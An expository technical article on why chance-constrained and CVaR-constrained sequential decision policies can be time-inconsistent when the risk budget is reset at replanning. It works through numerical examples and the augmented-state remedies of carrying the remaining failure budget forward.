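# Time inconsistency of chance-constrained and CVaR policies, compared with state-wise survival constraints

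## Risk limits over an episode and what it means for a plan to be time-consistent

In a sequential decision problem, such as running a chemical plant or managing a pension fund, an agent acts repeatedly, and chance events occur between its actions. Where some outcomes are ruinous, planners often want a limit on risk as well as a good average result. A common limit caps the probability of disaster over the whole run at, say, one per cent. An agent that has come safely through half the run and replans the rest with the same one per cent cap will often prefer a different course from the one it first chose. Economists, control engineers and computer scientists call this *time inconsistency*. Only some kinds of limit produce it, and whether it arises also depends heavily on how the problem is restated when the agent replans.

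### States, policies and failure

The usual model is the Markov decision process, and Geibel and Wysotzki (2011) give a plain version of it in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*. At each time step the agent observes a state x and takes an action u, and the environment moves to a new state x′ with a probability that depends only on x and u. Each step brings a reward, and the sum of the rewards is the return, R. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions based on either the current state alone or the whole history, meaning the states and actions so far. An episode is one run of the process from a starting state to its end.

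An absorbing state is one that the agent can enter but never leave. An absorbing failure state is one that represents death, destruction or some other disaster. Geibel and Wysotzki call these error states. In their own, fairly mild application, a tank with random inflows feeds a distillation column, and the liquid level and concentrations have to stay within set ranges.

Geibel and Wysotzki set a separate limit on the probability of failure, rather than attaching a large negative reward to failure and maximising the return. They object that with such a penalty, the designer does not know how probable failure is under the resulting policy. They also think it inappropriate, where lives are at stake, to count an explosion at a plant as a deduction from its yield.

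### Three kinds of limit

F is the event that the episode enters an absorbing failure state, and x_t is the state at time t. We compare three limits below.

| Limit | Formula | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Chance constraint | P(F) ≤ δ | Once, from the initial state |
| CVaR limit | CVaR_α(R) ≥ c | Once, from the initial state |
| State-wise survival constraint | P(F, given x_t) = 0 | At every state the agent visits |

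In the chance constraint, the risk budget δ is the total failure probability that the planner allows when the episode starts. The probability of F equals the expectation of a variable that is 1 on failure and 0 otherwise. Geibel and Wysotzki model this variable as a cost of 1, which the process incurs exactly once if it ends in an error state, so the expected total cost is the failure probability. Carpentier, Chancelier and colleagues (2010), in *Dynamic Consistency for Stochastic Optimal Control Problems*, use a similar variable for limits that must hold at every step, but theirs tracks success instead of failure. Their variable Y starts at 1, and each step multiplies it by 1 if the condition holds and by 0 if it does not. Once Y reaches 0 it stays there, like an agent in an absorbing state, so a condition on the whole path becomes a condition on the expected final value of Y.

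CVaR, or conditional value at risk, is the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes. The general formula is

CVaR_α(R) = max over u of { u − (1/α) · E[max(u − R, 0)] },

where the best u is the threshold at which the bad tail begins. Take an episode with four possible returns: 100 with probability 0.50, 40 with probability 0.30, 0 with probability 0.15, and −200 with probability 0.05. The expected return is 52. For α = 0.10, the worst tenth of the probability consists of the whole 0.05 at −200 and another 0.05 out of the 0.15 at 0, so CVaR is (0.05 × (−200) + 0.05 × 0) / 0.10 = −100. Note that the outcome 0 straddles the edge of the tail, and only a third of it counts. Averaging over every outcome no better than 0 would have given −50, which is the average of the worst fifth.

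Reweighting the outcomes gives the same number. Each probability is multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1/α, the new probabilities must sum to one, and CVaR is the lowest expected return that such multipliers can produce. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) gives an example with α = 0.5, where returns of 400, 200 and −100 have probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Their multipliers are 0, 1 and 2, and the CVaR is 50.

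Papers define α in two opposite ways, so readers need to check which one is in use. Shapiro and Pichler (2016), in *Time and Dynamic Consistency of Risk Averse Stochastic Programs*, call the measure Average Value-at-Risk, apply it to costs, and let 1 − α be the size of the tail, so the worst tenth is α = 0.9. Someone who took 0.9 as the tail size in the four-outcome example would average over the worst nine-tenths and get about 46.7 instead of −100. From here on, α is the size of the bad tail. CVaR approaches the ordinary expectation as α grows to 1 and the worst case as α shrinks to 0.

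The state-wise survival constraint requires the agent's policy to avoid failure with certainty from each state the agent visits, so there is no risk budget. In models that define a set of allowed disturbances without probabilities, this means that no allowed sequence of disturbances leads to failure. The viability kernel is the set of states from which some policy can meet this constraint. The constraint is severe, and Geibel and Wysotzki justify their own threshold by saying that avoiding error states completely is in general impossible.

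### When a CVaR limit is a chance constraint

Suppose the planner applies CVaR to failure alone. Let the loss L be 1 if the agent fails and 0 if it survives, and let p be the probability of failure. For a loss, the bad tail is the upper one. If p is at least α, the worst fraction α consists entirely of failures, and its average loss is 1. If p is smaller than α, failures fill only the share p/α of the tail and the rest of it is survival. So

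CVaR_α(L) = min(1, p/α).

The same result follows from Shapiro and Pichler's formula for costs, which in the notation used here is the minimum over u of u + (1/α) · E[max(L − u, 0)]. For u between 0 and 1, the expression equals p/α + u(1 − p/α). This is linear in u, with its minimum at u = 0 when p < α and at u = 1 when p > α.

A limit CVaR_α(L) ≤ c, with c below 1, therefore holds exactly when p ≤ cα, which makes it a chance constraint with δ = cα. With a tail of 5 per cent and a ceiling of 0.2, for instance, the agent may fail with probability at most 1 per cent. CVaR limits on failure therefore have the same problems as chance constraints when an agent plans again. A CVaR limit on the return is not equivalent to a chance constraint, because it also depends on how bad the bad outcomes are, which no single failure probability captures. Once p exceeds α, the CVaR of the failure loss stays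 at 1, so with a 5 per cent tail it does not distinguish a policy that fails 6 per cent of the time from one that always fails.

### Plans that remain optimal

The idea of a consistent plan comes from economists, who asked whether people who re-examine a consumption plan later will still want to follow it. Osogami and Morimura (2012), in *Time-Consistency of Optimization Problems*, extend the idea to random processes, with a decision maker who faces an optimisation problem at every time and in every state. The collection of problems is time-consistent if a policy that is optimal from a state s at one time is also optimal, at the next time, from every state s′ that the policy can reach from s with positive probability. The state here includes the history. Osogami and Morimura call time-consistency a minimal requirement for rational decisions, which is a stronger claim than the definition and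 needs its own argument.

Ordinary problems, in which the agent maximises expected return, meet the requirement. The reason is the principle of optimality, which Richard Bellman stated in 1957: whatever happens first, the rest of an optimal policy is optimal for the situation that results. In symbols, if V_t(x) is the best expected return from state x at time t, then

V_t(x) = max over u of E[r_t + V_{t+1}(x_{t+1})],

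where r_t is the reward at time t and the expectation is over the next state. To see why this works, suppose a plan were optimal at the start, yet at some state that it reaches with probability q its continuation fell short of the best available by an amount d. Substituting the better continuation would raise the expected return from the start by q × d and would change nothing in the other branches. The plan could not have been optimal after all. The argument needs the branches to be separate, and a risk budget for the whole episode ties them together, since more risk in one branch leaves less for the others.

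### Consistent plans and consistent evaluations

The same term also has a second use, and the two are easy to confuse. De Lara and Leclère (2015), in *Building up Time-Consistency for Risk Measures and Dynamic Optimization*, point out that stochastic control and the theory of risk measures have attached one name to two different notions. In control, consistency is a relation between the solutions of successive problems. In the theory of risk measures, it is a relation between successive evaluations of the same uncertain costs, and nobody need be choosing anything. *Controlled Markov Chains with AVaR Criteria for Unbounded Costs* (2015) gives both definitions. Let ρ_t(X) be the risk of a cost X as assessed at time t. The evaluations are time-consistent if

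ρ_{t+1}(X) ≥ ρ_{t+1}(Y) implies ρ_t(X) ≥ ρ_t(Y).

Put plainly, if X is sure to look at least as risky as Y tomorrow, it must look at least as risky today.

Few risk measures pass this test if one applies the same measure at every date. Shapiro and Pichler report a result for measures that depend only on the probability distribution of the outcome. Under certain regularity conditions, only the entropic measures (1/γ) · log E[exp(γX)] and their two limiting cases, the expectation and the worst case, pass. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) states the same result and adds that only the two limiting cases remain if the measure must also be coherent. (A coherent measure satisfies four standard axioms, one of which is that the risk of a weighted average of two outcomes never exceeds the same weighted average of their risks.) CVaR is coherent but is neither limiting case when α is strictly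 between 0 and 1, so it fails the test.

A constrained problem can be time-inconsistent even when the measures in its objective and constraint are both time-consistent. Osogami and Morimura give an example that minimises expected travel time subject to an upper limit on the entropic risk of delay. Both measures are time-consistent, but the constraint makes the problem inconsistent because a policy can satisfy the limit at departure and violate it at an intersection on the way.

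Shapiro and Pichler give an example of a time-inconsistent plan in a problem with no risk limit. The agent judges plans by their worst possible cost. The process enters one of two branches, and the agent then picks a number z between 1 and 2, which gives a cost of z in the first branch or 4z in the second. At the start, any plan with z = 1 in the second branch has a worst case of 4, whatever it prescribes in the first. A plan with z = 2 in the first branch therefore counts as optimal, even though an agent that reaches that branch could reduce its cost from 2 to 1. This failure is mild, because it arises only from the agent's indifference at the start, and solving the problem backwards from the last stage removes it. Shapiro and Pichler prove that if the evaluations are consistent, a plan that is the only optimum cannot fail in this way.

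### Which problem comes later, and what the agent may look at

Fixing δ or α at the start does not determine which problem the agent should solve halfway through the episode. It could apply the original δ again, which is a budget reset, or it could use the remaining budget, which is the failure probability that the original plan still allows given what has happened. These two problems may well have different solutions. Even Geibel and Wysotzki's clear definition allows both. They want an agent "placed in some state x" to keep its risk below the threshold, which can be read as a rule for the starting state or for every state along the way.

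In their 2010 paper, Carpentier and colleagues keep the constraint level the same in every later problem. They call this a "(naive) modelling choice" and add that it is questionable because the perception of the constraint may change over time. The claim that chance constraints are time-inconsistent is therefore incomplete, because whether it is true depends on which limit the agent faces later.

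Shapiro and Pichler note that one can make any problem time-consistent by adjusting the later objectives to suit the plan. Time consistency would then be meaningless unless something restricts the later problems. In *On a time consistency concept in risk averse multi-stage stochastic programming*, Shapiro (2008) proposes that what counts as optimal at a given state should not depend on states that can no longer occur. This restriction is reasonable, but it can conflict with a risk limit over an episode, because the remaining budget may depend on how the plan divided risk between the branch that occurred and the branches that did not.

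Whether a plan is time-consistent also depends on what information the policy may use. Carpentier and colleagues begin with a deterministic model of stock management. The solution to the same problem can be a fixed list of actions or a rule that maps the current stock and the date to an action. After any unforeseen disturbance, the rest of the list is suboptimal, but the rule remains optimal.

With random disturbances and an expected cost, a rule that depends only on the date and the current state is still enough. Adding a chance constraint on the final state changes that. At the start, the constraint limits the average failure probability over the distribution of possible states at time t. At time t, the agent observes one of those states. Imposing the original limit again then restricts the failure probability from that state alone, which may be looser or tighter than what the plan had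 assigned to it.

Carpentier and colleagues show that plans are time-consistent again if the policy may depend on the probability distribution of the state as well as the state itself. They concede that the resulting equation is intractable in practice, because a distribution is generally infinite-dimensional. In *Time Consistency for Multistage Stochastic Optimization Problems under Constraints in Expectation* (2022), Carpentier, Chancelier and De Lara later replaced the distribution with a finite-dimensional variable that tracks the constraint level, for problems whose disturbances are independent from step to step and take finitely many values.

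## How resetting the risk budget changes the plan

The agent's plan has to meet the risk limit only on average over all possible histories. If the agent later resets its risk budget, it applies that limit to the single history that occurred. How much this changes the plan depends on how the plan had divided the risk among the histories.

### The budget as an average over histories

Let h be a history up to time t. Then

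P(F) = sum over h of P(h) · P(F, given h).

The sum includes histories in which the agent has already failed, and for these P(F, given h) is 1. Suppose the plan uses the whole budget, so that P(F) = δ, and let q be the probability that the agent has failed by time t. The histories in which it is still alive have a total probability of 1 − q, and they share the remaining δ − q. Their average failure probability from then on is

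(δ − q) / (1 − q),

which is below δ whenever q is above zero. With δ = 0.10 and q = 0.04, for example, survivors have 0.0625 left on average.

An optimal plan usually divides the remaining risk unevenly among the surviving histories, because it takes risks where they bring the most benefit. After a history h with probability P(h), the failure probability can be up to δ/P(h) before that history alone breaks the limit. If P(h) is less than δ, the plan can even fail with certainty after h and still meet the limit. A reset gives every surviving history the same limit, δ. The agent can then take more risk in histories where the planned risk was below δ, and must take less where it was above δ.

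Wang and Gros (2021), in *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints*, prove the averaging result in terms of safety instead of failure. In model predictive control, a controller plans ahead, carries out only the first action and then plans again from the state it has reached. If the first plan keeps the system safe for the whole mission with probability at least S, then at any later time the probability of staying safe for the rest of the mission is also at least S on average, with failed runs counting as zero. Wang and Gros interpret this as a statement about frequencies, meaning that over many missions under the plan, at least a share S will succeed. In a particular mission, however, bad luck can bring the system to a state where the remaining probability is below S, so the result gives no assurance about a mission already under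 way.

Controllers of this kind replan at every step because the exact optimal policy is usually too hard to compute. The designer therefore has to choose a risk limit for each new plan, and the easiest choice is to reuse the original.

In their 2022 paper, Carpentier and colleagues show that a problem with a limit on an expectation can have an optimal policy that takes only the current state as input, but that the policy itself still depends on the initial state and the initial constraint level. Two agents in the same state at the same time may therefore need to act differently because they started in different states.

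### When a reset makes the agent bolder

In this example, an episode has two periods and δ = 0.10. In each period, the agent can take a safe action, which gives a reward of 0, or a risky action that kills it with probability 0.10. The risky action gives a reward of 1.1 in period one and 1 in period two, even if it kills the agent.

| Period one | Period two, if alive | Failure probability | Expected return |
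|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 0 | 0 |
| Safe | Risky | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| Risky | Safe | 0.10 | 1.1 |
| Risky | Risky | 0.19 | 2.0 |

Taking the risky action twice would exceed the limit, so the best plan is to take it in period one and choose the safe action afterward. Randomizing between actions does not help, because the total failure probability is 0.10 times the expected number of risky actions. The limit therefore allows one risky action on average, and that action is worth most in period one. This plan is the only optimum, so any later change of plan does not come from indifference between equally good plans.

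Suppose the agent takes the risk and survives. Its plan now has no remaining risk budget, because the branch in which it died used all of δ. If the agent resets the budget to 0.10, the risky action satisfies the limit again and gives a reward of 1 instead of 0, so the agent takes it. Its failure probability from the start is then 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.19, which exceeds the limit. Checking each plan separately would not reveal this, because each satisfied the limit when the agent made it.

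The effect compounds over more periods. Suppose there are ten, and the payment for the risky action falls slightly each time, so taking the risk now is always better than saving it for later. An agent that replans in every period with the full budget takes the risk every time. Its probability of dying over the ten periods is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 0.65, and the cumulative probability passes one half at the seventh period. To keep the total risk at 0.10 over ten such plans, the agent would have to cap the risk in each plan at about 0.0105.

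Each plan fails with probability at most δ, so the agent survives until the next plan with probability at least 1 − δ. After n plans, its failure probability is at most 1 − (1 − δ)^n. A single reset can therefore raise the risk from δ to almost 2δ, but no higher.

A reset does no harm if the agent has taken no risk yet and has no other branches to account for. If the risky action in the two-period example gave a reward of 1.2 in period two, the best plan would be to take the safe action first and the risky one second. The agent would reach period two with its full budget of 0.10, so resetting it would change nothing.

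The agent can also lose its risk budget without choosing to take any risk. Haviv's *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) gave an early example, which Chong, Miller and Adaska's *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (2011) reproduces and analyses. The process may spend at most 0.125 of its time in bad states, on average over the long run. From the initial state x, it goes with probability 0.5 to a group of states that it can never leave, where it spends 0.2 of its time in bad states and earns nothing. With probability 0.5 it goes to a state y, where the agent makes its only decision. Action a earns $10 per step, and action b earns $20 per step but spends 0.1 of the time in bad states.

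From x, action b would give an overall frequency of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15, which exceeds the limit of 0.125, so only action a is feasible. At y, however, an agent that applies the same limit afresh finds that b meets it, with a frequency of 0.1, and yields twice as much as a. The original plan allows a frequency of only 0.05 at y, because the other branch uses 0.10 of the 0.125 and the remaining 0.025 is divided by y's probability of 0.5.

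Chong and colleagues describe the difference of 0.075 as the part of the constraint "spent" in going from x to y. The word is a little misleading, since the agent at y has visited no bad states and made no choice. The whole difference comes from the branch that did not occur. The same is true in the two-period example, where that branch is the agent's death.

### When a reset makes the agent more cautious

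In the next example, a rare history occurs, and the plan had given it more than an average share of risk. The risk budget δ is again 0.10. With probability 0.95, the episode goes smoothly and carries no further risk. With probability 0.05, the agent is damaged but still alive and must choose whether to continue or abort. Continuing gives a reward of 10 and leads to failure with probability 0.5, while aborting gives a reward of 0 and is safe.

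Calculated at the start, continuing after damage adds 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 to the failure probability, a quarter of the budget, and 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 to the expected return. The best plan is therefore to continue. Once the damage has happened, continuing has a failure probability of 0.5, so an agent that resets its budget to 0.10 has to abort. If it may randomise, it can continue one time in five, but it still gives up four-fifths of the expected return from continuing.

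The reset here lowers the overall failure probability from 0.025 to zero, even though the planner had been willing to accept 0.10. Aborting wastes money if the 0.10 limit is the share of a large fleet that the owner is prepared to lose. But if the limit is meant to cap the danger to any one agent at any one time, the original plan was objectionable from the beginning.

Ho, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, take the second view. Their example is a rover that has to pass through one of two tunnels. Rocky ground in tunnel A would damage its wheels at a cost of 10, and the expected cost must not exceed 5. A chance constraint is a special case of such a limit. Tunnel A initially has a 0.5 probability of being rocky. The rover then takes a sensor reading that is right 80 per cent of the time, which changes that probability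 to either 0.8 or 0.2. The expected cost of going through tunnel A is 8 after the first reading and 2 after the second. The two readings are equally likely, so the average is exactly 5.

In a simplified version of the problem, the optimal plan under the limit is to choose tunnel A whatever the reading. Its expected reward is 12, against 10 for choosing tunnel B at the outset. Half the time, however, the rover will get the bad reading and drive on at an expected cost of 8, even though an alternative within the limit is available. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction" and stress that it comes from how the problem is posed, not from a fault in the algorithms that solve it.

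If the rover plans again after the bad reading with the limit of 5, it switches to tunnel B and avoids the expected cost of 8. But Ho and colleagues point out that the rover would have earned a higher expected reward by committing to tunnel B from the start than by setting out for A and then replanning. The plan to take tunnel B was feasible all along, so the reset leaves the rover with less reward than it could have had within the limit. In the two-period survival example, the reset increased the return but broke the limit. An agent that intends to reset its budget later should account for the reset when it makes its first choice.

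### Squander or save

The best-known illustration is a lottery that Chow and Pavone (2015), in *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*, call the "squander or save" example and attribute to Haviv. It seems to come from Chong and colleagues, who contrast it with Haviv's example. The limit tightens at the later state in Haviv's problem but can become absurdly loose in the lottery.

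In Chow and Pavone's example, a person wins the lottery with probability 0.1 and, win or lose, then decides whether to squander or save. Costs are negative and represent satisfaction, so lower is better. After a win, squandering has a cost of −50 and a bankruptcy probability of 1, while saving has a cost of −30 and a bankruptcy probability of 0.05. After a loss, squandering has a cost of −20 and a bankruptcy probability of 0.4, while saving has a cost of −10 and a bankruptcy probability of 0.2. The overall bankruptcy probability must not exceed 0.3. Without randomising, the person has four possible plans.

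| After a win | After a loss | Bankruptcy probability | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save | Save | 0.185 | −12 |
| Squander | Save | 0.280 | −14 |
| Save | Squander | 0.365 | −21 |
| Squander | Squander | 0.460 | −23 |

Only the top two plans meet the limit, and the better of them is to squander after a win and save after a loss. But a person who has won and applies the limit of 0.3 afresh must save, because squandering makes bankruptcy certain. The reset makes the winner more cautious, as it did the damaged agent.

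Chow and Pavone describe the inconsistency correctly, but they make an arithmetic error when they solve the problem with a method that carries the remaining budget forward. They report an optimal value of −12 and a policy of saving in both cases. Their condition is that the average of the budgets after a win and after a loss, weighted by 0.1 and 0.9, must not exceed 0.3. Budgets of 1 and 0.2 satisfy it, since 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28, and they allow the plan worth −14. Resetting the limit to 0.3 after the draw gives the value of −12.

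The slip changes the lesson of the example but not the method. With −14 as the answer, the consistent plan is the reckless one, and carrying the budget forward commits the winner to it, whereas −12 made it look as if treating the budget consistently turns a reckless plan into a prudent one. Chong and colleagues offered the lottery to illustrate the concern that a win is so unlikely that a person who wins can do anything without violating the constraint. With the numbers above, squandering after a win stays within the limit whenever the chance of winning is at most one in eight, and the rarer the win, the more easily it does so.

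The value of −14 is the best only among plans that do not randomise, the only plans Chow and Pavone consider. A person who may toss a biased coin can do better by taking risk where it lowers the expected cost most. Always squandering after a loss lowers the expected cost by 9 and adds 0.18 to the bankruptcy probability, a reduction of 50 per unit of risk. Squandering after a win lowers it by 2 and adds 0.095, or about 21 per unit. The best randomised plan therefore always saves after a win and squanders after a loss with probability about 0.64. Its expected cost is −17.75, and its bankruptcy probability is the full 0.3 allowed.

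A reset to 0.3 changes this plan in both branches. After a win, where the plan had a bankruptcy probability of only 0.05, the person can now squander with probability about 0.26. After a loss, where the plan had a bankruptcy probability of about 0.33, the person has to reduce the probability of squandering from 0.64 to 0.5. The overall bankruptcy probability is still exactly 0.3, since it is 0.3 in each branch, but the expected cost worsens to about −17.03, only because the reset spreads the same total risk evenly.

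Chow and Pavone also give an example with a limit on variance, where the original plan looks even stranger. A first stage costs 0 or 10 with equal probability, and the natural course adds 10 in either case. The total is then 10 or 20, with a variance of 25. If the limit is below 25, the agent has to adopt another plan, which adds 20 after a first cost of 0 and 10 after a first cost of 10, so the total is always 20 and the variance is zero. After a lucky start, the agent deliberately incurs an extra cost of 10 just to make the two totals equal. If it resets the limit at that point, both continuations have zero variance, so it takes the one that adds 10 instead of 20.

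### Resetting the tail of CVaR

With CVaR, the agent resets the tail size α. The problem arises even when CVaR is the objective rather than a constraint. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) gives an example with α = 0.1 and two choices. At state A, the agent can accept a sure loss of 4 or move right. Moving right pays 2 with probability 0.9 and leads to state B with probability 0.1. At B, the agent can take a sure 0 or a gamble that yields −2 with probability 0.1 and 1 with probability 0.9.

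From A, the worst tenth of outcomes consists exactly of the cases in which the agent reaches B. If it plans to gamble there, the tail contains −2 with probability 0.01 and 1 with probability 0.09, so

CVaR = (0.01 × (−2) + 0.09 × 1) / 0.10 = 0.7.

If the agent plans to take the certain 0, the CVaR is 0. The best plan is therefore to move right and gamble at B. When the agent reaches B and applies α = 0.1 to the outcomes still possible, the worst tenth is the outcome −2. The gamble's CVaR is now −2, which is worse than 0, so the agent abandons its plan and takes the certain 0.

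Viewed from A, every outcome at B falls in the worst tenth, so the plan compares the options at B by their ordinary averages, 0.7 and 0. Reapplying the criterion at B takes the worst tenth of those outcomes, which is the worst hundredth of the original distribution. The agent therefore becomes far more cautious than its criterion required at the start, and changing its choice lowers its value under that original criterion by 0.7.

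After good luck, a reset can have the opposite effect. Suppose that with probability 0.1 the episode ends with a return of 0, and with probability 0.9 the agent reaches a favourable state. There it can take a certain 2, or a gamble that returns 10 with probability 0.99 and −1 with probability 0.01. Evaluated from the start, the certain 2 gives a CVaR of 0, because the tail is all zeros. The gamble adds a 0.009 probability of −1 to the tail, which lowers the CVaR to −0.09. The chance of 10 does not affect the CVaR because it lies above the tail, so the plan is to take the 2. If the agent resets α to 0.1 in the favourable state, the gamble has a CVaR of (0.01 × (−1) + 0.09 × 10) / 0.10 = 8.9, compared with 2 for the certain return, and the agent gambles.

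CVaR limits also lack a useful property of chance constraints. If the agent cannot have failed before some stage, and its failure probability is at most δ from every state it may be in at that stage, then its failure probability from the start is also at most δ, because it is an average of those probabilities. Chow and Pavone present a problem with only one policy in which a CVaR limit holds in every state at the second stage but fails at the first.

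An agent can satisfy a CVaR limit in every situation it may reach next and still violate it overall. Suppose α = 0.5, so that CVaR is the average of the worst half of outcomes, and the limit requires it to be at least 0. The process enters one of two branches with equal probability. In the first, the return is −2 with probability 0.25 and 2 with probability 0.75, so the worst half averages 0. In the second, the return is always 0. Both branches meet the limit. From the start, however, the worst half of all outcomes consists of −2 with probability 0.125 and 0 with probability 0.375, which averages −0.5. Within the first branch, returns of 2 make up the rest of the worst half and offset the losses. When the branches are pooled, zeros from the second branch replace those returns.

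Gagne and Dayan also simulate the effect of a fixed α over a longer task. An agent starts in the top row of a small grid. It receives a reward of 3 for leaving on the right, −2 for leaving on the left, and −15 for falling off the bottom. Any move may accidentally push the agent down a row, and moves to the right are twice as likely to do so as moves to the left. With α = 0.18, an agent that applies the same α in every state heads right at first, but turns back toward the left exit if an accident pushes it into a lower row. An agent that follows the plan that was best at the start keeps going right even in the bottom row, although it would have gone left if it had started there with the same α.

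The two agents behave more alike at higher or lower values of α, where they either head for the goal from every state or give up at once. Gagne and Dayan fitted models of risk-averse choice to data from 792 people in a laboratory task with two decisions per trial, but found the task too simple to distinguish a fixed α from the alternatives. A designer who tests an agent only on short or easy problems may therefore see no sign of inconsistency.

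An agent can reset α without explicitly replanning. In distributional reinforcement learning, the agent learns the whole distribution of returns that may follow each action, not only the average. A natural way to make it risk-averse is to have it choose, in every state, the action whose distribution has the best CVaR at a given α. This rule applies the original α again at every step, so the reset is part of the policy. Gagne and Dayan took their fixed approach from work of this kind. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) cites a 2022 finding by Lim and Malik that several algorithms built on this framework learn a policy that is optimal neither for CVaR measured once from the start nor for CVaR applied recursively at each step.

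## Carrying the remaining failure probability in the state

An agent that resets its budget discards a number its original plan depended on. Carpentier and colleagues centered their 2010 paper on this point, tracing the inconsistency of chance-constrained problems to "an inappropriate choice for the state variable". In control theory, the state is the minimum information an agent needs to choose optimally from now on. A dam operator under a chance constraint needs more than the date and the water level, because these do not show how much risk the operator can still take.

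People who hold this position accept the limit the planner set at the start and whatever plan is optimal under it. If the agent later prefers another course, they conclude that its state description is incomplete. Their remedy is an augmented state, which adds the remaining budget to the ordinary state.

### The update after each step

Suppose the agent has a budget b and takes an action that causes failure at once with probability p. Each surviving next state x′ has probability P(x′), and these probabilities sum to 1 − p. Let b(x′) be the budget that the agent will have if it arrives in x′. The agent stays within b as long as

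p + sum over x′ of P(x′) · b(x′) ≤ b.

Subtracting p and dividing by 1 − p gives the largest average budget that the survivors can have:

(b − p) / (1 − p).

With b = 0.10 and p = 0.04, this is 0.0625, which equals the average over surviving histories in the previous section. The agent can now compute it one step at a time, without going back to the start.

The rule is simpler in terms of survival. If the agent must survive the rest of the episode with probability s, and it survives a step that has failure probability p, the new requirement is s/(1 − p). In the example, this is 0.90/0.96 = 0.9375. If the agent then survives a step with failure probability 0.03, the requirement becomes 0.9375/0.97, or about 0.9665, which leaves a failure budget of about 0.0335. Because survival probabilities multiply, the result doesn't depend on how often the agent updates the requirement.

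Plain subtraction would have left 0.06 instead of 0.0625 after the first step. This is slightly too strict, because the agent faces the later risk only if it survives the earlier one. The difference is small when the budget is small, and some of the controllers described below do not correct for it.

In the two-period example, the agent uses its whole budget of 0.10 on the first risky action, so the rule leaves it with (0.10 − 0.10)/0.90 = 0. It therefore chooses the safe action in period two, as it had planned. In the ten-period example, where resetting the budget each period gave the agent a 0.65 probability of dying, it would now take the risky action only once.

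### Dividing the budget among the branches

The rule fixes only the average remaining failure probability, so the plan must also specify how much each surviving branch receives.

The agent that suffers damage with probability 0.05 cannot die in the first step, so its budgets in the two branches must average 0.10, its starting budget. Continuing after damage needs a budget of 0.5, which contributes 0.025 to that average. The smooth branch can then have a budget of up to 0.075/0.95, or about 0.079. If the damage occurs, the agent's budget rises to five times its starting value, and the agent continues as planned. The average budget among survivors can never exceed the old budget, but the budget in a single branch can rise well above it.

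Chow and Pavone (2015), in *Stochastic Optimal Control With Dynamic, Time-Consistent Risk Constraints*, turn this choice into a dynamic programming algorithm. Let V_k(x, b) be the lowest expected cost from state x at stage k when the failure probability from there on may be at most b. For a limit on failure, their equation becomes

V_k(x, b) = min over u and b′ of { c(x, u) + sum over x′ of P(x′) · V_{k+1}(x′, b′(x′)) },

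where c is the cost of the current step and the budgets b′ must satisfy the inequality above. The agent chooses an action and, at the same time, a budget for every state in which it may find itself next. (Chow and Pavone's own version is more general, and allows a one-step risk measure in place of the average.)

The algorithm needs two passes. The first finds the lowest risk that any policy can achieve from each state, since no policy can meet a smaller budget. The second works backwards from the last stage and computes V for every state and every feasible budget. During the episode, the agent looks up the action for its current state and budget, observes the next state, and looks up its new budget. Chow and Pavone prove that the resulting policy, which depends on the past only through the budget, is optimal.

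They illustrate this with a machine that an operator can either maintain, at a cost, or leave alone for free. A working machine will still work at the next stage with probability q if it is maintained and with a lower probability h if it is not. Suppose we measure risk by the probability of a breakdown. If the limit on this risk is at least 1 − h, the operator leaves the machine alone. If the limit is between 1 − q and 1 − h, the operator pays for maintenance, and if it is below 1 − q, no action meets it.

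The difficult part is choosing b′, which contains one number for every possible next state. Chow and Pavone warn that this optimisation can be large and is in general not convex, so a search that makes small improvements may stop at a poor solution. The "squander or save" lottery shows how this happens. For a winner who may not randomise, any budget from 0.05 up to just below 1 gives a cost of −30, and a budget of 1 gives −50. Moving a little more budget to the winning branch therefore brings no benefit until there is enough to squander. If the winner may randomise, the cost falls steadily as the budget increases, and the difficulty disappears in this example.

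In the paper that contains the lottery, Chow and Pavone also give a formula for updating the budget once the optimal plan is known. Let R(x) be the failure probability of that plan from state x. Then

b_{k+1} = b_k + R(x_{k+1}) − R(x_k).

The budget rises or falls by as much as the plan's own failure probability. The best non-randomised plan is to squander after a win and save after a loss. Its bankruptcy probability is 0.28 at the start, 1 after a win and 0.2 after a loss. The budget of 0.30 therefore becomes 1.02 after a win, which imposes no limit because it is above 1, and 0.22 after a loss. The unused 0.02 carries over unchanged into both branches. The formula is useful for tracking the budget, but it does not help find the plan, since R is the risk of a plan that the agent already has. Chow and Pavone call it conceptual for this reason.

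### From a distribution to a single number

Carpentier and colleagues did not begin with a budget. Their 2010 solution adds the whole probability distribution of the state, μ, as predicted from the start of the episode. This works because μ moves without any randomness. Once the planner has chosen a rule for acting at time t, the distribution at t + 1 follows by calculation. The chance constraint then becomes a condition on where μ ends up:

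V_T(μ) = expected final cost under μ if the failure probability under μ is at most δ, and infinity otherwise.

For earlier times, V_t(μ) is the minimum, over decision rules, of the expected cost at time t plus V_{t+1} of the next distribution. This is an ordinary deterministic problem, and its solution stays optimal for the same reason as the stock-management rule in the paper's first example.

The agent has to keep using the predicted distribution μ even after it observes its actual state. Replacing μ with the observed state would remove the branches that did not occur, along with the record of how much risk the plan had allotted to each. The method is intractable, and Carpentier and colleagues (2022) also point out that its rules hold for only one level of the constraint, so the planner has to recompute them whenever that level changes.

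The 2022 paper replaces μ with one extra number per constraint, z, which starts at the limit. It is a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present one. In symbols,

z_{t+1} = z_t + D_{t+1}, where the expected value of D_{t+1}, given the past, is 0.

The planner chooses D_{t+1} as a function of the next disturbance. A dry month may raise z and a wet month may lower it, provided the changes average to zero. At the end, every run has to satisfy

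g(x_T) ≤ z_T,

where g is 1 if the final state is a failure and 0 otherwise. So z must have reached at least 1 in every run that ends in failure, and it must not be negative in any other. A condition on the probability of failure has become a condition that holds with certainty, on the pair (x, z).

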